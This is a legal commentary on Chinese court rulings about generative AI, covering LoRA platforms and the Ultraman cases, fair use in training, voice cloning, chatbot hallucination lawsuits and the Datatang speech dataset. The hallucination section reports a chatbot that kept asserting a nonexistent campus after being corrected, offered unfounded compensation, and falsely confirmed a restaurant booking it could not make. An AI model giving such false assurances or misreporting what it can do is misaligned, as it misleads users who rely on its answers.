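The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected this defence on 25 September 2024. It agreed that the company had not infringed directly, since there was no evidence that it had provided the pictures jointly with its users. It also agreed that the company did not necessarily have to check training images in advance. But the company would be liable for contributory infringement, or helping others to infringe, if it was at fault. The court found fault for four reasons, which China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* translates from the court's announcement.

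The first was that the company, unlike the developer of an open-source base model, adapted models to particular uses, served consumers directly, charged membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. The second was that the infringement was obvious, because Ultraman is well known and copies appeared on the homepage.

The third reason depends on how LoRAs work. A platform usually cannot predict what its users' prompts will produce, because the output is partly random. But an Ultraman LoRA reliably produces images of Ultraman, and anyone on the platform could use it repeatedly. The court concluded that the company should have foreseen the infringement.

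The fourth was that the company had done too little to prevent it. The company had stated in its user agreement that it would not review what users uploaded. After SCLA sued, it blocked the material and began background checks, which the court took as proof that it could have acted sooner. If courts disregarded such fixes, companies could wait to be sued before doing anything, though companies may dislike having the fixes used as evidence against them.

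The court awarded SCLA 30,000 yuan, including expenses. It also ordered the company to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs, stop offering those LoRAs, and take effective steps against further infringement (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026, in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). The court did not order the wider deletion that SCLA wanted, because the company only had to remove material that directly infringed SCLA's rights.

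According to Hogan Lovells, SCLA appealed over unfair competition, pointing to 18 pictures and models that bore some resemblance to Ultraman. On 30 December 2024 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the original judgment. It held that the Copyright Law should decide SCLA's complaint because the complaint rested on copyright, and that unfair competition law was a supplement and should not penalise the same conduct twice. The court also found that the defendant had not intended to gain an improper advantage, and counted in its favour the measures it took after being sued.

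### Why the service's role mattered

In the Guangzhou case, the user supplied only a name. Everything that made the picture look like Ultraman came through Tab, so the court treated Tab as the copier, although another company's model generated the picture. In the Hangzhou case, users supplied the pictures, trained the LoRAs and decided whether to publish them. The company resembled a video site that hosts pirated films, and the court asked whether it knew or should have known about the infringement, as it would for such a site.

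The distinction is not clear-cut, because Tentacle AI also generated pictures for users who typed prompts, much as Tab did, and under the Guangzhou court's reasoning it might have been a direct copier too. The claims partly explain the difference. The Guangzhou judgment rested on reproduction and adaptation, which depend on who made the copy, while SCLA's copyright claim in Hangzhou was about making works available online, which depends on who put them there. A claimant who sued a LoRA platform for reproduction might get a different result.

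The kind of liability affects how much precautions protect a company. Contributory infringement requires fault, so a platform that takes reasonable precautions is not liable at all. The Guangzhou court, by contrast, found copying before it considered fault. With a complaints channel, warnings and labels, Tab might have avoided damages, but it would still have had to stop generating images of Ultraman.

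A Shanghai case with almost the same facts as the Hangzhou one shows how much precautions can matter. The owner of Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, sued a platform and a user who had trained a Medusa LoRA there and published it. On 3 November 2025, the Jinshan District People's Court held the user directly liable and cleared the platform. The user had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). MLex reported in May 2026 that an appeal court had upheld the ruling.

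According to the summary in *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the platform was not liable because it had warned users, set up complaint and review systems, removed the models promptly, updated its screening and forwarded the owner's notices. The Medusa LoRA presumably produced Medusa just as reliably as the other LoRAs produced Ultraman, so predictable output alone cannot make a platform liable. The Hangzhou company lost because it also displayed the copies on its homepage and did nothing until SCLA sued.

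The Shanghai and Guangzhou rulings conflict on adaptation. The Shanghai court held that the user had put too little creative work into the LoRA and the pictures for them to be copyright works, so it found no infringement of the adaptation right. The Guangzhou court treated pictures with new features as adaptations without requiring a human author. The Shanghai view fits the statute better, since the Copyright Law defines adaptation as altering a work to create a new, original one. The owner usually loses little under this view, because a picture that keeps the recognisable parts of a character can still infringe the reproduction right.

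In none of these rulings did the courts say how to divide liability among the user, the platform and the developer of the base model when all three contribute. Hogan Lovells' lawyers argue that it would be unreasonable to give a deeply involved user the copyright in a picture while making the platform bear most of the liability for it. That could happen if courts follow *Li v. Liu* on authorship and SCLA's lawsuits continue to target only platforms.

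### What the courts have said about training

SCLA also complained in Hangzhou that the company had used Ultraman in training, and asked for the training data to be deleted. Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng, of the law firm Han Kun, quote the Hangzhou Internet Court's response in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (2026). The court said that developers generally use works in training to analyse them and extract patterns that help create new works, not to reproduce their original expression. It added that the works are generally kept only temporarily during the analysis, and that the public never sees them.

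The court concluded that training could count as fair use, which needs neither permission nor payment, unless there was evidence that the developer was using works for their original expression, that training had interfered with the normal use of the works, or that it had unreasonably harmed the owner's interests. The court favoured a "relatively lenient" standard for collecting data and training models, and a stricter one for generating and using content.

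The court's remarks on training did not decide the case, because the company lost over what its platform made available. The court also attached conditions to those remarks, and the Ultraman LoRAs would have failed the first one, since users trained them to reproduce Ultraman's appearance. CMS therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as China's first judgment that training is fair use and as an important breakthrough.

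The Shanghai court was stricter. It held that the user had reproduced Medusa's original expression for commercial purposes, from the extraction of pictures for training through the training, publication and use of the LoRA. The Han Kun lawyers take this to mean that assembling a training set can itself be unlicensed copying. They contrast the decision with the Hangzhou ruling and conclude that Chinese courts have no uniform standard.

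The two rulings may be compatible, however, because the Shanghai court was judging a model of a single character, while the Hangzhou court's remarks were about generative AI in general. The legal scholar Li An proposes a similar distinction in *机器学习的版权规则*. Training that does not use a work's expression would need no permission. Training that learns how people in general write or draw would be fair use, though owners could opt out. Training that imitates a particular author would need a licence, unless it was for research. The Medusa LoRA clearly falls into the last category. It is harder to classify a general model that has learned from millions of pictures but can imitate one illustrator on request.

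### The illustrators' suit in Beijing

A pending case in Beijing raises that problem. Four illustrators are suing over Trik, an image generator associated with Xiaohongshu, the social media platform where Li posted the portrait. They say its developers trained it on their work without consent, and they claim infringement of their reproduction and adaptation rights, among others. Ma (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, calls it the first Chinese case on whether training with copyrighted works is infringement.

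KrASIA's *China finds itself in copyright storm as creatives protest* describes how the dispute began. An artist known as Snowfish put Trik's pictures beside his own, pointed out similarities in specific elements, and stopped posting on Xiaohongshu. He objected to both the training and the platform's user agreement. Another artist, Qing Tuanzi, refused mediation and chose to sue.

The case was still before the Beijing Internet Court when Ma's guide appeared in 2025. The Han Kun lawyers' survey of April 2026 discusses the Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings on training but no judgment on Trik. The best clue to the outcome is a 2025 speech, quoted in the survey, by Du Changhui, vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, which would hear an appeal. Du said that courts should emphasise access to data during pre-training and the protection of rights when models generate and distribute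 content. That favours Trik's developers on training, though the speech does not bind the judges.

The court could also decide the case on the user agreement. If the agreement lets the platform use what people post, the developers may argue that they had permission, and the court might not have to rule on fair use. The illustrators and developers would then dispute whether standard terms that few users read can authorise training.

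### The statute and the problem of copies

The SPC's September Opinions leave open whether training on others' works is legal. The drafters' commentary, which An reports, gives arguments on both sides. The most technical argument concerns the Copyright Law.

The Copyright Law gives authors control over reproduction, including digitisation. Article 24 lists 12 permitted uses, none of which is AI training, and also allows "other circumstances" provided for by laws or administrative regulations. A permitted use must also not interfere with the normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the author's interests. American judges can weigh four open-ended factors and apply fair use to new kinds of use. The drafters report the objection that China's rules leave no room for training. Ma agrees that training is hard to fit into the current law, but notes that some courts have not followed the list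 strictly.

This is a strong objection to what the Hangzhou court said. The court's three conditions closely resemble the general limits in Article 24, but those limits normally matter only for uses on the list. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025) supports fair use for training but acknowledges the uncertainty and calls for legislation or a judicial interpretation to settle it. A law or a State Council regulation would be safer than an interpretation, because the catch-all mentions only those two sources.

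The Han Kun lawyers suggest a way around the list, arguing that training sometimes involves no "reproduction" because a computer may hold a work in memory only briefly before deleting it. China opposed treating such temporary copies as reproductions when countries negotiated the WIPO Copyright Treaty. In an earlier case about Yicha, a service that converted web pages for mobile phones, a Shanghai court asked whether the copies were brief, technically necessary and without economic value of their own. Yicha lost because it kept converted novels on its server.

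That case shows that this argument may achieve little. A developer who collects works into a dataset and stores it on disk has made lasting copies, as the Han Kun lawyers accept. Developers also have reasons to keep their data, such as training the next model or checking what went wrong with the last one. The September Opinions require developers who deny infringement to produce evidence about their training data, so a developer who deletes the data still needs to keep good records of it.

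### Should developers need permission?

The drafters' first argument for allowing training is that it resembles human learning. A person may read a thousand novels and then write one without paying the other authors. Training also usually does not reproduce the works or affect their normal use.

The comparison explains why nobody should own the general patterns that a model learns. But copyright restricts copying a book, not reading it, and developers generally copy works to train on them. In *从技术本位到利益平衡* (2025), Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin argue more broadly that most defences of training rely on an inaccurate account of the technology and overlook what the finished model is for. They propose that courts consider the model's purpose, the safeguards against infringing output, the type and quality of the works, and the stage of training. The more the use transforms the works and the less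 it threatens their market, the stronger the case for fair use.

This approach would distinguish a research tool from a generator used to sell pictures to an illustrator's former clients. It would also make the result hard to predict, since a developer may train a model before deciding how to use it, and others may later adapt it for other uses.

The second argument, which the drafters report as a view, is that a large model needs an enormous number of works with scattered owners, so licensing them one by one would be extremely expensive and would hold back AI. Li Mingxuan, of Renmin University, makes a similar argument about data generally in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* (2025). Li argues that developers cannot obtain permission through the market because there are so many holders and it is so hard to trace how anyone has used their data, and that free use would then increase social welfare, usually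 without harming the holders' market interests.

The argument is convincing for millions of forum posts, whose authors would each receive almost nothing. It is weaker for a news archive or picture library with one owner, and it does not apply to someone who trains a LoRA on a single character. High transaction costs also do not justify a price of zero. Ma mentions proposals for a statutory licence, which would let developers use works without asking but require them to pay. That would avoid millions of negotiations, but someone would still have to set the rates and work out whom to pay.

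Another possibility is to let owners opt out. *技术中立视角下人工智能模型训练的著作权合理使用* argues that they can protect themselves with technical measures that stop automated collection. Chinese technical standards from 2025 already include a provision against collecting data that a website has marked as off limits. The Han Kun lawyers read the standards as generally requiring permission, but for material gathered from the web this provision is closer to an opt-out. An opt-out works well for a publisher with its own website, but an illustrator who posts on Xiaohongshu doesn't control the site's settings and would be relying on the company accused of using the pictures.

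Opponents of free training point out that a model can reproduce works from its training data or generate content that competes with them. Supporters can answer that the courts should deal with infringing output when it appears, as they did in both Ultraman cases, without restricting training that mostly leads to non-infringing output. This is a good answer for copies, such as the song lyrics that OpenAI's model was accused of memorising and reproducing in a case decided in Munich in November 2025 (Zhang Chi, Liu Xinyan and colleagues, *AI领域数据合理使用的司法实践与产业启示*, 2026).

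It deals poorly with competition from AI. Copyright does not protect style, so a generator can take an illustrator's commissions without producing infringing pictures. If training does not infringe either, the illustrator has no claim at any stage. Supporters may reply that a human imitator could do the same, but a human cannot fill thousands of orders a day and does not usually need to copy the illustrator's whole portfolio first. Whether that difference should give the illustrator a right to payment is a choice about who should benefit from AI, and the Copyright Law was not written with that choice in mind.

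The drafters also record a more modest objection, that training varies too much for a single rule, because how much protection a work should get depends on the nature of the training and whether its purpose is commercial. American rulings support this. In June 2025, according to Zhang Chi and colleagues, a Californian court held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but not keep a library of some seven million pirated ones. They say that China has yet to settle how to treat pirated sources, or where to draw the line between commercial and research training. A Chinese court could rule on pirated sources without resolving the rest, because a developer who takes pirated copies has a much weaker excuse than one who collects what authors have chosen to publish.

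## Cloned voices and false chatbot answers: two cases on harm to individuals

AI can also harm people who have no copyright to defend. A company can use it to copy someone's voice, and a chatbot can give false answers that mislead its user or damage someone else's reputation. Chinese judges decide these disputes mainly under the Civil Code. In 2024 a trial court, the Beijing Internet Court, awarded a voice artist 250,000 yuan over a synthetic copy of her voice. In 2025 another trial court, the Hangzhou Internet Court, awarded nothing to a chatbot user who had sued over a false answer about a university.

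### How one recording became a product

Cao (2024) reports in *AI-generated voice mimicry infringes on rights* that Yin, a voice-over artist, found audiobooks online that used her voice without her consent. She traced the voice to an app called Moyingongfang, which offered it under the name "Moxiaoxuan", according to Shine's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case*. Moxiaoxuan was a text-to-speech product, so customers could type any text and hear it in Yin's voice.

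Yin's voice reached those customers through five companies, according to the Beijing Internet Court's collection of AI cases. A media company had hired Yin to make sound recordings and owned the copyright in them. It gave the audio to a software company under a data agreement. The software company built the synthetic voice from just one of the recordings and sold it on a cloud platform that another company ran. The app's operator bought the voice through a fifth company, which placed the order, and connected it to the app through a programming interface without altering it.

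Yin sued all five. She claimed 600,000 yuan and asked for the software company and the app operator to stop using the voice and apologise. She relied on Article 1023 of the Civil Code, which applies the rules on a person's likeness to the voice as far as they fit. Those rules forbid making, using or publishing a person's likeness without their consent, unless the law provides otherwise.

The media company and the software company replied that they had permission. On 23 April 2024 the court rejected this defence, holding that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others process the speaker's voice with AI. The data agreement therefore gave the software company no right to process Yin's voice, since the media company had no such right to pass on and Yin had not given informed consent. The ruling is sensible because the owner of a recording has paid for one performance and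 can sell copies of it, but a clone can read texts the artist has never seen, including for clients who would otherwise have hired her.

The media company and the software company had to pay the 250,000 yuan jointly. The court based the sum on the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played this one. The other three companies paid nothing because they were not at fault. According to a case summary from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the app operator did not know the voice was unlicensed, had paid a reasonable price for it and could reasonably assume that the seller had permission.

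The app operator still had to apologise in writing, as did the software company. The court treated the unauthorised use as an infringement in itself and considered fault only when deciding compensation, much as the Guangzhou court did in the Ultraman case. It did not need to order the two companies to stop, since they had already withdrawn the product. The media company did not have to apologise, apparently because Yin had not asked it to.

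The court was generous to the app operator, because anyone buying a synthetic voice can ask whose it is and whether that person agreed. It was stricter in a later case about a well-known education expert. A livestreamer had promoted a bookseller's parenting books with footage of the expert's lectures and a clone of the expert's voice. The bookseller argued that it had not made the video, but the court held it jointly liable with the streamer because it had commissioned the promotion, could review the video and should have foreseen the risk. The bookseller did have a much clearer warning than the app operator, though, because the video showed a well-known face, while the app operator had bought an anonymous voice from a software catalogue.

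### Whether listeners can recognise the person

Yin's rights covered the synthetic voice only if people could tell that it was hers. The court reasoned that a human voice is distinctive and stable, so someone who has heard it often or at length can identify the speaker. A synthetic voice is identifiable if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The judges compared the two voices in court and found them highly consistent. The software company had used only Yin's voice, which also supported her case.

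The words "people in the relevant field" matter to voice artists, who are mostly unknown to the public but familiar to the producers who hire them. A court in Chengdu left those words out in December 2024 when it ruled against an artist in a dispute over an AI voice called "Meng Shuai". According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, the artist submitted four voiceprint reports that put the similarity between the two voices at 88% to 95%. The app's owner submitted two that put it at about 65%, and said it had trained its model on open-source or licensed data without cloning anyone's voice.

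The Chengdu judges listened to the samples and found some resemblance, but not enough for the general public to associate the AI voice with the artist. They gave the voiceprint reports no weight and said the artist had to tolerate similarity "within reasonable limits". They did not make the company disclose its training data, so nobody established whether it had used the artist's recordings.

Marks & Clerk criticises the court for rejecting objective evidence. This is only partly fair, since the two sides' reports differed by more than 20 percentage points and measured acoustic similarity, which does not determine whether a listener would recognise someone. The firm's criticism about the training data is stronger. Two people can sound alike by chance, so the origin of the voice is often the best evidence of whether a company copied it. In Yin's case, the defendant admitted that it had trained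 its AI only on her voice, so nobody disputed the origin. The Chengdu artist had no such admission, and the only party that could have established where the voice came from was not required to do so.

The SPC has since sided with the Beijing court, choosing Yin's case as a typical case on 26 May 2025. A voice artist can now cite the ruling as the SPC's preferred approach. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) loosely compares this to an American court marking a decision as precedential, but a typical case carries less authority than that. The SPC's September 2026 Opinions also forbid recognisable clones of a person's face or voice without consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

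A test based on recognition does not help someone whose data went into a product that no longer resembles them. The Beijing court faced this problem in a face-swapping case. A company had taken videos of Liao, a blogger who appears in historical costume, and replaced Liao's face with another to make templates for paying users. Viewers could no longer recognise Liao, so the court found no infringement of Liao's likeness rights. But the software had to analyse Liao's face and expressions to blend in the new face, so the court held that the company had processed personal information without consent. Liao received an apology and compensation for emotional harm. A voice artist whose voice a developer has blended with other people's might be able to make the same argument, though she would still have to prove that the developer used her recordings.

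### A campus that did not exist

In the Hangzhou case, Liang used a general-purpose chatbot app on 29 June 2025 to look up information about applying to a university. The app's answer included false details about one of the university's campuses. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the campus did not exist. Such errors are called "hallucinations". They occur because a language model generates probable text, which may be false even when it reads like fact.

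Liang objected, but the app kept generating replies that described the campus as real, as well as an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information proved wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the app generated a reply that acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there but claimed only 9,999 yuan, arguing that the answer had misled him and that the company had promised to pay. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account of the case and calls it the first lawsuit in China over a generative AI hallucination.

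The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) notes that the full judgment was not public in February 2026, so the reasoning is known only from summaries.

### Why the offer did not bind the company

Under Chinese law, a promise is binding only if it is a "declaration of intent", an expression of someone's will to create a legal obligation. The court held that an AI system cannot make one because the law does not recognize it as a person. For the same reason, it cannot act as a company's agent, representative or messenger.

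The offer could still have been the company's own, made through software, as when a shop's website displays a price. The court rejected this for three reasons. The company had not used the model to set or communicate any such offer. It had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. And neither general opinion nor business practice made it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated promise.

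These reasons depend on the facts, so a company could lose a different case. A retailer that uses a chatbot to quote prices or approve refunds has chosen to deal with customers through it, and they may reasonably take its replies seriously. An incident in Zhenjiang in May 2026 came closer to that situation. A diner asked an AI app to reserve a restaurant table, and the app confirmed the time and number of guests and told the diner what to say on arrival. The restaurant didn't accept such bookings, and the app couldn't make them.

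Legal Daily asked two professors at the China University of Political Science and Law about the incident for *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (2026). One, Zhang Linghan, said that a platform cannot excuse itself merely by pleading "hallucination", and cannot use that plea at all if it has failed to take due care or has led users to trust it unreasonably. A confirmed dinner booking is easier to believe than a chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan, which almost anyone would doubt. The app's developer could evidently prevent the error, because when the newspaper's reporter later tried to book a table, the app replied that it could not do so directly.

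### Why Liang had to prove fault

Liang also argued that the company had wronged him by supplying false information. Chinese law holds the maker of a defective product liable without proof of fault (strict liability). The Hangzhou court instead applied the ordinary rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant was at fault.

It started from the 2023 rules on generative AI, which describe the technology as a "service". It added that a chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard, and that its output is not usually highly dangerous. It also said that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control the answers, and that strict liability could overburden providers and hold back the industry.

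The label is the weakest of these reasons, because regulators wrote the 2023 rules to supervise companies, not to decide who compensates whom. The point about quality standards is stronger. An inspector can test a kettle against a fixed list of requirements, but no list covers every question people might ask a chatbot. The argument from control supports both sides, because a provider can't predict a particular answer but can make wrong answers rarer, which a user can't do.

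Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent time and money checking facts and going to court. This was purely financial harm, with no injury to his body, property or reputation. The court said such a loss does not by itself make the defendant's conduct wrongful, so it had to ask whether the company had broken a duty of care.

### The precautions that counted

The court said that providers must strictly screen out content the law forbids, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and use standard industry techniques to make answers more reliable. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in a comment published with Song and Wu's article that the first duty is a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates forbidden content. For accuracy, the provider only has to make a reasonable effort.

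The company had put warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the screen. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's question for the model to draw on. According to CTILS, it had also completed the required security filing and assessment, and it gave the court evidence of several layers of safeguards. The judges decided this was enough for a general-purpose service. They said they would expect more of one that offered health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

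A test based on industry practice is workable, but a company can pass it by being no worse than its rivals. The test also applies to the system as a whole rather than the disputed conversation, in which the app kept repeating the error after Liang had corrected it. The court also said that providers should give an immediate, specific warning when a user's major interests are at stake. Many families would count the choice of a university as such an interest, yet the court accepted the general notices in this case.

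But Liang offered no evidence of any loss, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions about where to apply. He would have lost under strict liability too, because it also requires proof of harm and causation. The case is therefore a poor test of who should bear the loss when a wrong answer does real damage.

### When the false answer is about someone else

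Li, the claimant in a Nanjing case, had a stronger claim. Li had looked up their own name in a search company's app, which showed an AI answer with an invented story that Li had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. Beside it was a photograph of Li in work clothes. Li complained to the company by email without success, then sued. The court found that the company had damaged Li's reputation and ordered it to apologise in writing, according to Liu Ruya (2026), in *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？*, a report for the newspaper Workers' Daily.

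The Nanjing judges treated the company as the producer and publisher of the answer because its system had assembled the information and displayed it publicly. They said this called for a higher standard of checking than the Hangzhou court had required. The difference is easier to justify given who was harmed in each case. Liang could read the warnings and check the university's website, and eventually did. Li could do nothing about what strangers read, and a notice that AI makes mistakes would not have restored Li's reputation among those who believed the story.

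People who pass on a hallucination can be liable too. A blogger in Hangzhou published an AI-generated article that falsely described an unrelated firm as an important subsidiary of a well-known company. The well-known company sued, and the court ordered the blogger to pay 30,000 yuan and publish a correction. It held the blogger liable for publishing the article for profit without checking it or labelling it clearly, despite knowing that it came from AI and might be wrong.

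### Should claimants have to prove fault?

Both internet courts made compensation depend on fault, but fault was much easier to prove in the voice case than in the chatbot case. The companies that cloned Yin's voice had taken something from an identifiable person, and they could have avoided the infringement by asking her permission. No single step would have prevented the chatbot's false answer to Liang about the campus. To show that the company had been careless, he would have needed to know how it trained and tested the model and how often the model made such mistakes, and outsiders rarely have that information.

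Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, writes that claimants struggle to prove the elements of liability, above all causation, when AI generates false information about a person. As a compromise, Zhu proposes that if the defendant is liable as a processor of personal information, the court should presume fault and let the defendant disprove it. In other cases, the claimant should still have to prove fault.

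Judge Xiao, who heads a division of the Hangzhou Internet Court, defends the fault rule in another comment published with Song and Wu's article. Xiao argues that traditional products have a fixed form, known functions and a limited range of risks, while a chatbot generates a new answer to each open-ended request. Heavy liability at this early stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation. Xiao also thinks judges can raise the standard of care case by case as the technology improves.

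Others agree for different reasons. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, argues that calling AI "high-risk" does not justify strict liability, and that a fault test lets courts consider everything each party did. A Workers' Daily commentary, which Li Shigong (2026) quotes in *Can you sue AI for lying?*, warns that frequent penalties for hallucinations could stifle experimentation. The SPC's September Opinions also make ordinary fault the default for harm involving AI. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, reports that the SPC's reason was again that the technology and the industry are at an early stage.

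The worry that strict liability would burden a young industry is reasonable for a general chatbot. It answers questions on every subject, often for free, and its provider could face claims over bad recipes and wrong train times as well as serious errors. But the requirement to prove harm and causation would defeat many of those claims, as it defeated Liang's. Strict liability would mainly help people with real losses who cannot find out what went wrong inside the company. Judges who accepted the young-industry argument would also have to decide at some point that the industry had matured, and nobody has proposed a way to tell.

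Presumed fault would deal with the problem of evidence more directly, because a careful company could still win by producing its records. The Hangzhou defendant did much the same when it documented its safeguards, so the change would add little burden for well-run companies. It would matter more in a case like the one in Chengdu, where the company did not disclose its training data and won. But judges cannot adopt the presumption on their own because, as Zhao explains, it applies only where a law specifically provides for it.

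The Personal Information Protection Law does so for companies that process personal information, which gives Zhu's proposal a basis in existing law. The proposal could help someone like Li, whose criminal record was invented by an AI system. It would not help a person who loses money because a chatbot gave wrong information about a university, a medicine or a contract. That person would still have to prove what the company did wrong.

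## A speech dataset offered by a competitor: the Datatang case

Datatang, a data company in Beijing, sued Yinmu, a technology company in Shanghai, for offering downloads of voice recordings that Datatang had collected to train AI. The trial court treated the recordings as a trade secret and awarded Datatang 102,300 yuan. The appeal court disagreed that they were a trade secret, because Datatang had published them itself, but it found that Yinmu had competed unfairly and left the award unchanged.

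### The recordings and the claims

Developers use datasets like Datatang's, which pair recordings with transcripts, to train speech recognition models. The model converts each recording into text, and training adjusts the model to bring its text closer to the transcript. Such data is expensive to produce because someone has to find speakers, record them and check the transcripts.

Datatang's dataset contained 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech. Datatang had the speakers' permission to record them and spent money and labour on the work, according to *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of technology cases from the Beijing Party committee's office for law-based governance. Datatang then registered the dataset under a pilot scheme for recording who holds data, and received a Data Intellectual Property Registration Certificate.

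Yinmu, which stores and labels data and offers training services, put 200 of these hours, about 13% of the total, on its own website. Datatang said Yinmu was using the download to get visitors to register as members.

Datatang had already released those 200 hours to the public. They are probably the corpus listed as *aidatatang_200zh* on OpenSLR, a website for sharing speech data, which has the same owner, length and type of licence. The OpenSLR entry describes 600 speakers and transcripts that are more than 98% accurate. Datatang has since had the files withdrawn. The licence, a standard one from Creative Commons, let anyone copy and share the recordings for non-commercial purposes if they credited Datatang and did not distribute altered versions. The courts called this "open source", although programmers usually reserve that term for licences that allow commercial use.

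Datatang asked for more than 700,000 yuan and an apology. It based its claims on a property right in data, copyright, trade secret law and the general clause. The Beijing High People's Court, which supplied the account in the Beijing collection, comments that claimants have to try so many legal grounds because the law has too few rules on data.

Yinmu replied that Datatang had no rights on any of these grounds, had collected the voices unlawfully, and could not complain about data it had made public. Yinmu also said it had complied with the licence by giving credit and having no commercial purpose.

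The Beijing Internet Court heard the case on 14 December 2023. Officials from the national intellectual property office and representatives of more than ten internet companies watched, because no Chinese court had yet ruled on the legal effect of data registration certificates.

### Why copyright and secrecy failed

Datatang based its property claim on Article 127 of the Civil Code, which only refers to other laws that protect data. Chinese law has no specific claim for infringing registered data, as Huang, Fan and Song of Zhejiang University point out. Datatang therefore had to rely on one of the older laws.

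Copyright can protect a dataset as a compilation if its maker selected or arranged the contents in an original way. For example, an anthology of old poems can qualify because the editor's selection may be original, even though anyone may reprint the poems. The appeal court found nothing original in how Datatang selected and arranged its speech data.

The same is probably true of most training data. A developer wants a wide range of speakers and sentences, in an order that software can read, and another with the same aim would make much the same choices. The money and effort spent on a dataset do not qualify it for copyright, which requires originality.

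Chinese copyright law also lets the maker of a sound recording control its copying and online distribution, even if the recording is not original. That right looks well suited to a speech dataset, but the judges did not list it among the disputed issues. A future claimant with recordings might do better to claim this right first, though it is not available to the owner of a text or sensor dataset.

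The Beijing Internet Court held that the dataset was a trade secret and that Yinmu had unlawfully disclosed and used it. On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court called this an error because, before Yinmu disclosed or used the data, Datatang had already told the public on its own website where to download the 200 hours and how to train a model with them.

The licence did not make the recordings secret, because it limited what people could do with them, and trade secret law requires a holder to limit who can get them. Datatang's complaint did not cover the other 1,305 hours, which may still have been secret. The correction matters beyond this case because, under the trial court's approach, a company could publish data to attract users and then sue them for disclosing a secret.

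### How breaking a licence became unfair competition

The appeal court set out which law should apply to which kind of dataset. *Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies* (Wu and Dong, 2025) describes this as a framework for deciding such cases. If a dataset is public and its contents are selected or arranged in an original way, judges should consider copyright first. If people in the field cannot readily obtain the dataset, trade secret law may apply. If it is public but unoriginal, judges may still protect it under the general clause, depending on the circumstances.

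Datatang's 200 hours of recordings were public and unoriginal. The judges found that Datatang still had an interest worth protecting, because it had invested technology, capital and labour in the recordings, which had commercial value and gave it an advantage over competitors. They then had to decide whether Yinmu had acted dishonestly.

The licence gave the court a more definite standard than "business ethics", because Datatang had published its conditions and Yinmu, as a data company, could be expected to understand them. According to Huang and colleagues, the court found that Yinmu had broken the licence's ban on commercial use and had used Datatang's competitive resources to benefit its own platform. Offering a dataset as a free download can still be commercial use if the purpose is to recruit members.

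This is an unusual use of a licence, because a Creative Commons licence mainly permits things that copyright would otherwise forbid. If Datatang had no copyright in the dataset as a whole, Yinmu probably did not need permission to copy it, leaving aside any rights in the individual recordings. The judges did not have to resolve this, because they used the licence as evidence of how an honest data company would behave. That solution is sensible, but it means conditions on a website may restrict competitors even where copyright does not.

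The court is less clear about how strictly competitors must follow such conditions. China IP Law Update's *Beijing IP Court Releases 2024 Annual Cases* (2025) reproduces the court's own summary in English. The rule in that summary is that compliance with the licence is a "critical factor" in judging business ethics, but the court's commentary on the same page treats unlicensed commercial use as unfair competition in itself. A start-up that trained a product on data licensed only for non-commercial use, without passing the data on, could still argue under the rule that it had not harmed competition, but it would lose under the commentary.

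The harm to Datatang is the least obvious part of the ruling. Datatang lost no sales of the 200 hours of recordings, because it was giving them away. But its loss was real, though hard to measure, because a free sample can attract customers for the paid product and Yinmu was using Datatang's sample to build its own membership.

The trial court used its discretion to award Datatang 100,000 yuan in damages, plus 2,300 yuan for enforcement costs. The award was about a seventh of what Datatang had asked for, and the damages came to 500 yuan per hour of speech. The court refused to order an apology because Datatang's loss was purely financial. It did not order Yinmu to delete the files because Yinmu had removed them after receiving the court papers. The appeal court left the award unchanged even though it had rejected the finding on trade secrets.

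### What the certificate proved

Both sides' arguments depended partly on where the recordings came from. The courts accepted Datatang's certificate as preliminary evidence that it had a property interest in the dataset and had obtained the data lawfully, which left Datatang with less to prove. Yinmu could have rebutted the certificate, but it had no evidence that the collection was unlawful.

The certificate did not prove that the dataset was original or secret, or that Yinmu had acted unfairly. It also did not create a right that Datatang could enforce by itself. In its commentary, the appeal court added that a certificate's effect depends on the case, and that its weight depends on who issued it and how carefully they checked. The court also said that companies without a certificate can prove their interest by other means.

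These cautions are justified because registries differ widely in what they check. Zhao Jiayi and Cheng Zhiting (2025) compare them in *數據知識產權登記的理論基礎與規範構造*. Shanghai and Shandong examine whether the application is true and lawful. Beijing, where Datatang is based, checks only the paperwork, after the applicant has had the data notarised or deposited a record of it as evidence. Beijing's rules require the data to be undisclosed, yet Datatang's registered dataset included 200 hours that it had offered to everyone, so a judge cannot infer secrecy from a Beijing registration certificate.

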